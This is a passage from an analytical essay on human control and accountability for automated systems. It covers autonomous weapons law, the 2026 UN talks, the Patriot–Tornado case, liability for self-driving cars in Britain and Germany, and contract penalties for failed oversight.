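The demand for human control is strongest for weapons, because a wrong decision can kill someone and no appeal can reverse it, but outside inspection is weakest there. A regulator can refuse to approve a commercial AI model until its maker provides better evidence, while no outside body has that power over an army. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, and armies keep their test results secret, partly so that enemies can't learn how to fool the weapon.

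### Two formulas

Campaigners, many governments and many scholars call for "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase from 2013 with papers that proposed it as a legal requirement for individual attacks. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, trace it to the premises that machines should not apply force without any human control and that some kinds of human control are not good enough. Someone who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the attack.

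US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot.

The best argument for "control" is that it covers what happens after the decision. A commander may judge the situation carefully at noon, but by one o'clock a school bus may have entered the area where the weapon is searching for trucks, and someone must still be able to limit what the weapon does.

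The best argument for "judgment" rather than "control" is that a court can examine the decision to fire an artillery shell, even though nobody controls the shell afterward. A person can also control a weapon closely and still use it badly. The directive's procedures are also more precise than its formula. It requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, training for operators, and senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get input from the operator. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approval in urgent cases, and some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from that approval.

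Neither "meaningful" nor "appropriate" comes with a threshold, and some people consider this an advantage. Abbink and colleagues say many governments welcomed "meaningful human control" because it left room for some autonomy, non-specialists could understand it, and it avoided the old argument about how to define autonomy. The right amount of control also varies with the weapon and where it is used. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone that hunts vehicles in a town.

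Vague words also let governments agree while meaning different things. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment in a September 2026 text create no new legal standard and need not mean constant direct control. Such an agreement can still become useful if courts later decide what the words require, as American judges did in competition law. But very few attacks come before a court, so the wording may remain vague for decades.

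### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

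A weapon could meet both conditions without anyone watching it. Having an operator approve every shot would not ensure that it met either one.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews attempts to make human control checkable. Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed if-then rules for weapons. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the human control required. A person might confine the weapon to a fixed set of conditions, supervise it and step in when necessary, or control every critical event.

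For automated cars, Calvert and colleagues developed a model to score how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The score makes designs easier to compare, but someone still has to decide what score is high enough. Calvert also finds it striking that one framework for weapons covers only the operator, although designers, commanders and governments influence the weapon too.

### Testing the idea on an air-defence system

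In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery received no identification signal from the jet, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

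People made that decision, so the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon. But the case is a useful test of both conditions because so much about it is public.

The relevant human reason was that the battery should not shoot at friendly aircraft. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising missiles were broad, so a friendly jet could match them if its identification signal failed. A tester could have discovered this by replaying a flight path with and without the signal. If the computer treats the jet as friendly with the signal and as a missile without it, the system is tracking the signal rather than the human reason not to fire.

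Tracing fails too, because the necessary knowledge was spread among different people. The designers could know how broad the criteria were, and the air planners could know where British jets would fly. The battery's crew lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air picture, and their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. An examiner could ask everyone involved what might make the computer mistake a jet for a missile, and how likely that was there that night. If nobody can answer both questions, no single person understood the risk.

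The case also exposes a weakness in if-then rules. Suppose a rule lets the crew only supervise when the target is a missile, but requires an officer's approval when it is an aircraft. The Patriot had classified the jet as a missile, so its mistake would also have selected the looser form of control. The rule should depend on something the weapon doesn't work out itself, such as whether friendly aircraft are due in the area.

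### Limits that a tester can check

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), their expert group's December 2025 draft, contains many limits that a tester with access could check. The table applies these limits to an air-defence battery.

| Limit or measure | Possible test | What the draft leaves open |
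|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Show the battery missiles, military jets and airliners, and see which it selects | Which types to allow |
| Area and duration | Present targets just outside the zone and just after the time limit | How large and how long |
| Number of attacks | Present more targets than the limit allows | The number |
| Ability to abort | Order a stop at random moments, including after launch | Whether people must be able to stop it, since a self-destruct mechanism can be enough |
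| Operator training | Mix false alarms into simulated attacks and score the crew | The pass mark |
| Realistic testing | Add jamming, decoys and broken identification signals | How realistic, and who observes |
| Legal review | Ask for the review of the version in use | Whether anyone outside the state may read it |

Most of these are measures that states "should" take. The draft, which the group accepted only provisionally, also says that human judgement and control "is needed", but does not specify how much.

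Limiting how long and over what area a weapon operates can greatly reduce the number of mistakes it makes. Suppose an air-defence battery mistakes one civilian aircraft in 10,000 for a target, and 100 civilian aircraft cross its zone every hour. It would make an average of 0.06 such mistakes in six hours, but about seven in 30 days. Halving the zone's radius would roughly halve the number of aircraft that cross it, and therefore the number of mistakes.

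Testers need to see the battery handle about 30,000 aircraft without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below one in 10,000. They could disconnect the launchers and let the battery watch real traffic for 300 hours. However, its performance on airliners with working signals is weak evidence of how it would treat a damaged jet flying home through jamming.

Some limits on targets are easier to test than others. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asks states to restore a clause that would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. A tester can show a weapon pictures of tanks and buses and count its mistakes, but can't tell from the pictures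 whether soldiers are still using a bus. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such a weapon might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, reminded the expert group in March that such reviews are already a legal obligation, although the draft lists them among the things states "should" do. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules.

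Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. This resembles a provider's self-assessment under the AI Act, except that no market surveillance authority can later demand the documents.

The reviewer also has to know what belongs to the weapon. In September 2026 the expert group adopted a definition that covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas the previous version required them to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording may cover much more equipment. Under the old wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery could fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third device attack it, and these roles can change between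 attacks. A reviewer who tests only one combination may miss the one that causes harm.

### The commander's judgment

The law of war's rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates. The law provides no common unit for measuring harm and advantage, whereas in the earlier example parliament valued a wrong suspension at €3,000. The advantage also depends on the battle plan. Destroying an ammunition truck may matter a great deal if the truck is supplying an attack tonight, but very little if the attack has been called off.

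An inspector can check whether the commander received an estimate of civilian harm, how accurate earlier estimates were, and whether the commander recorded the reasons before the attack. But two competent officers with the same file may still disagree about whether two expected deaths are excessive. A test could measure how often officers disagree, but the majority would not necessarily be right.

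With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to judge proportionality in advance for every attack the weapon might carry out. This is much easier when the weapon operates for six hours over open sea than for a month over a city. Numerical limits are valuable, even though they don't measure proportionality, because they restrict the decision to situations a person can foresee.

### Why a treaty partner can't easily check the software

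Arms inspectors can count missile silos, but autonomy is harder to verify because it is mostly a matter of software. Depending on its program, the same drone, with the same camera and warhead, might wait for an operator's order or choose its own targets. After the inspectors leave, an army could install software that lets the drone choose.

A state could give its treaty partners a hash of the approved software, as the benefits agency does with its log. Inspectors could then check that a particular drone runs that version, but they couldn't easily check thousands of drones in the field. The state would also be reluctant to show them the program itself, because an enemy who knew how it recognised tanks could disguise a tank.

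Battlefield evidence is of limited help because a destroyed truck looks the same whether a person or a program selected it as a target. The December 2025 draft leaves each state to investigate incidents through its own "internal mechanisms" and makes exchanging review practices voluntary.

A treaty can work without inspections. States have largely respected the UN convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which has no inspection system. But laser injuries to soldiers' eyes are evidence of a breach, and autonomous targeting may leave no comparable evidence.

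### The UN talks in 2026

The wording on human control weakened during the talks. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025, a statement that such control "is needed" had replaced the prohibition. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report didn't fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

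The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start those negotiations. Decisions require consensus, so any state can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a majority first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Under the draft text at about two o'clock on the last night, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

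Løvold favours a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same outcome. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the result and repeated its demand for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

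### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Without a treaty, a software supplier can try to set limits by contract. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

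The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its army fights. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when no specific law prohibits autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The terms OpenAI published bar the Pentagon from using the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In department policy, the standard is again "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud and not on the weapons themselves. Where a model runs is much easier to check than whether someone exercised appropriate judgment, but it is only a proxy, because a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a weapon with a data connection.

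## Deciding who answers when intervention fails

Sooner or later a limit or a supervisor will fail, and someone must then answer for the harm. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

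A log alone provides none of this. Suppose the benefits agency has a perfect record of claim 4471, showing that reviewer R3 approved a suspension without opening the landlord's letter. If the claimant has nowhere to complain, or if the inspectorate can read the log but can't order a payment, she will know exactly why she lost her money but still not get it back.

It also matters who has to explain, because R3 can say why she didn't open the letter, but only her managers can say why she had 250 cases that day.

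### The moral crumple zone

The person closest to an accident often takes the blame for a system they could barely control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation instead of the human.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explanations that consider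 only their mistakes.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Htin reports in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. This driver had more control than the operators in Pennsylvania, since she could have watched the road. But Uber relied on her to stay attentive, and people who passively monitor a fairly reliable system predictably lose attention.

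An inspectorate could test whether R3 is in a crumple zone by giving the same file to ten other reviewers, with 100 seconds each. If eight of them approve the suspension, R3 did what most reviewers would have done, and punishing her won't protect the next claimant. If nine open the letter and cancel the flag, her decision needs explaining. Repeating the test with ten minutes per file would show how much the caseload contributed.

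### Ordering people to do what they can't

Htin argues that a regulator who requires people to do a task they cannot reliably perform is in effect mandating a breach of duty. Social workers who use risk scores face a similar problem. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child dies, and for the bias if they follow a biased score.

The AI Act doesn't directly put R3 in this position, because its oversight duties fall on the provider and the deployer. She is more likely to face discipline under her employer's rules. The argument applies better to the agency, which, with four reviewers, might breach a duty of effective oversight from the first day. Unlike R3, though, the agency can hire more people or stop using the software. A seeded-error test can also show in advance whether the task is possible.

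To decide who was careless, Htin uses a formula from American negligence law. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution although

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose four more reviewers would cost the agency €1,200 a day and raise the share of wrong flags caught from 60 to 70 per cent, with no extra false alarms. They would prevent five wrong suspensions a day, worth €15,000 at parliament's earlier figure of €3,000 each. The agency is negligent if it doesn't hire them, whatever R3 did with claim 4471.

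Htin would also have courts presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes harm nobody can explain, unless the developer followed a recognised standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. Courts could apply this rule easily, but it would protect a well-managed company whose product still makes too many mistakes.

### The case for naming someone

The best reply to Elish and Htin is that when no particular person is responsible, everyone can assume someone else is checking. A supervisor who is named as responsible has a reason to ask for more staff and to put objections in writing. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the AI Act's overseer is. In practice the deployer chooses the overseer and may pick someone with little power.

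Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a better model. It lets the government require a self-driving company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it gives the authorities. The individual must consent to the nomination. If the company withholds safety information or provides false information, that individual also commits the offence unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

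This is fair because the individual can check the information before it is released. The equivalent at the benefits agency would be a manager who sets the caseload and can halt the suspensions. A manager with the title but no budget would be in the same position as R3.

### When provider and deployer are both at fault

Under the AI Act, the provider has to design software that people can oversee, and the deployer has to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. This division of duties works well when only one party has failed. The provider should answer if the screen never shows the landlord's letter, and the agency should answer if it uses untrained reviewers.

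Faults can also combine. Suppose tests show how many of the 50 wrong flags reviewers miss under different conditions:

| | Light caseload | Heavy caseload |
|---|---|---|
| Clear screen | 5 missed | 10 missed |
| Confusing screen | 10 missed | 20 missed |

The agency's reviewers work with a confusing screen and a heavy caseload, and they miss 15 more errors than they would under the best conditions. The provider can argue that its screen alone would add only five misses, and the agency can argue the same about its caseload. Neither accepts responsibility for the other five. The Act has no formula for dividing them, so the parties have to do it by contract or a court has to decide.

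*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a responsibility gap from a liability gap. In a responsibility gap, the people who helped cause a harm lacked the control that would justify blaming them. In a liability gap, the victims bear the loss because nobody has to compensate them. A law can close the liability gap without assigning blame, as motor insurance often does.

### One crash under British and German law

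British law calls the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person is generally not guilty of an offence for how it drives, but remains responsible for things like unpaid tolls. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for keeping the car capable of driving safely and legally. If the car breaks traffic law, the government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

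Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as published by Haufe, whoever activates the automated system still counts as the driver. The driver may look away from the road but must take over at once when the system prompts them to.

Suppose a car on a motorway signals the woman in the driving seat to take over. She is watching a film and doesn't react. When her time to respond runs out, the car stops in its lane, and a van hits it, injuring the van's driver.

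In Britain, a person asked to take over from an automated car loses her immunity from prosecution when the time allowed for taking over ends. Prosecutors must still prove an offence, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* doesn't allow them to treat everything the car did as her doing. Her immunity returns if the crash resulted from the car's failure to deal safely with an unanswered request. She needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, such as a record showing that the hazard lights stayed off. Prosecutors must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt that the car's failure caused the crash.

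In Germany, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for compensation even without fault, and a software defect is normally no excuse, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault unless she shows that she took proper care, which would be difficult after she ignored the request. The van's driver can claim directly from the car's insurer. British insurers also compensate victims of such accidents, under a 2018 law that Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes.

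If the van had hit the car three seconds after the request, while the car was still driving itself and the woman still had time to respond, she would be immune from prosecution in Britain. A time stamp would be almost enough to establish this. In Germany, "at once" means without culpable delay, according to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, so a court would have to decide whether a careful driver would already have reacted. The British rule is easier to test, but the German one can take account of a driver who saw the danger early and did nothing.

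For driverless vehicles, German law creates a "technical supervisor", a person outside the vehicle who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. The law doesn't presume that the supervisor was at fault, so a victim who sues the supervisor must prove negligence. The vehicle's keeper is still liable regardless of fault, which protects the victim without making the supervisor take the blame for the system's failures. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, point out that private owners could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties, so the keeper will usually be a business. Britain instead plans to license operators, which would be generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems on driverless journeys.

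Neither system has been tested much in practice. The British definition of a user-in-charge did not take effect when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* received royal assent. In Germany, no driverless vehicle had an ordinary operating permit in April 2026. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced early that year that they were dropping the features that let drivers look away, because of high costs and low demand.

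### When missing evidence counts against the maker

After paying the van's driver, the German insurer can try to recover the money from the carmaker. The parliament's researchers report that such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. The EU's new Product Liability Directive should help. It makes clear that software is a product, and it covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Germany still had only a ministry draft in May.

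Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. For this second presumption, the claimant must also show that the defect or the link is likely, although Htin describes the presumption as automatic. The maker can rebut either presumption, for instance with its logs.

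A maker has to disclose only evidence that it has, so it can't hand over a record of the takeover request if the request was never logged. The claimant could then rely on technical complexity. A product is also presumed defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. Courts will have to decide whether a missing log is such a breach.

These presumptions may give makers a stronger reason to keep good records than inspections do. Suppose poor records save a carmaker €100,000 a year. If an inspectorate checks one maker in 50 each year and fines those with poor records €1 million, the expected fine is only €20,000 a year. But if the carmaker faces ten €100,000 claims a year, and good logs would defeat six of them, poor records cost it €600,000. Deleting a log that proves a fault doesn't help the maker much, because the court may presume the fault anyway.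 Victims have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so the maker also has a reason to keep logs longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum.

The directive does little for the benefits claimant. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, and it targets makers rather than an agency that uses their software badly. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made evidence easier to obtain in claims based on fault, including claims against users of AI. The European Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and has proposed no successor, so the claimant has to rely on national law.

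### A model of penalties for poor oversight

Contracts can also make someone pay for failed oversight. Suppose the agency hires a firm to review its flags but can't see whether the firm's staff read the files. The firm could promise to pay whenever a missed error comes to light. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, models how large a promised payment courts will enforce. It covers contract penalties, not regulators' fines, and identifies a risk that the limit will be too low for the promise to show that the oversight is real.

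If the agency can prove a share *θ* of the missed errors, the firm must promise at least 1/*θ* times the loss to cover it on average. Suppose *θ* would be 85 per cent but falls by two fifths, to 51 per cent, because the firm's checking tool uses the same AI model as the agency's software and misses the same mistakes. The firm must then promise 1.96 times the loss, or about €5,900 for a €3,000 suspension.

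In the model, American courts enforce only the loss itself. English courts may enforce up to four times the loss, a figure taken from a case about default interest, if they recognise real oversight as an interest worth protecting. The expected multiple *m* then changes from one round of contracts to the next:

*next m* = 1 + 3 × *F*(*m*)

*F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise of *m* times the loss would be large enough. If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, that share is 46 per cent, the next multiple is 2.38, and the multiple keeps rising until it reaches four. If they expect 1.5 times the loss, the share is about 1 per cent and the multiple falls back to one. The tipping point between these two outcomes is an expected multiple of 1.77.

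Insurers could push the multiple below that point. If they stop covering AI-related losses, as some did in January 2026, firms may be unable to afford large promises. In the model, a severe and long enough insurance shortage reduces the enforceable multiple to one, where it stays for a very long time even after insurance returns.

These results depend on two assumptions in particular. The first is that every contract promises the maximum of four times the loss, and courts enforce either that full amount or only the loss. If contracts instead promise just the multiple people expect, the formula becomes 1 + (*m* − 1) × *F*(*m*). An expected multiple of two then gives 1.46, and the tipping point disappears. The second assumption is that courts protect the interest in oversight only where such promises already work. The paper acknowledges that no court has decided this. If courts never protect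 that interest, the multiple is always one, and if they protect it everywhere, judges set the limit. Computer-checked proofs confirm part of the model's logic but can't show that courts behave this way.

The model also includes only one way to show that oversight is real, a promise to pay, but seeded errors are another. The agency could pay the firm less in any month when its staff catch fewer than 90 per cent of these errors or raise too many false alarms. According to the paper, clauses written as price adjustments fall outside the rule on penalties.
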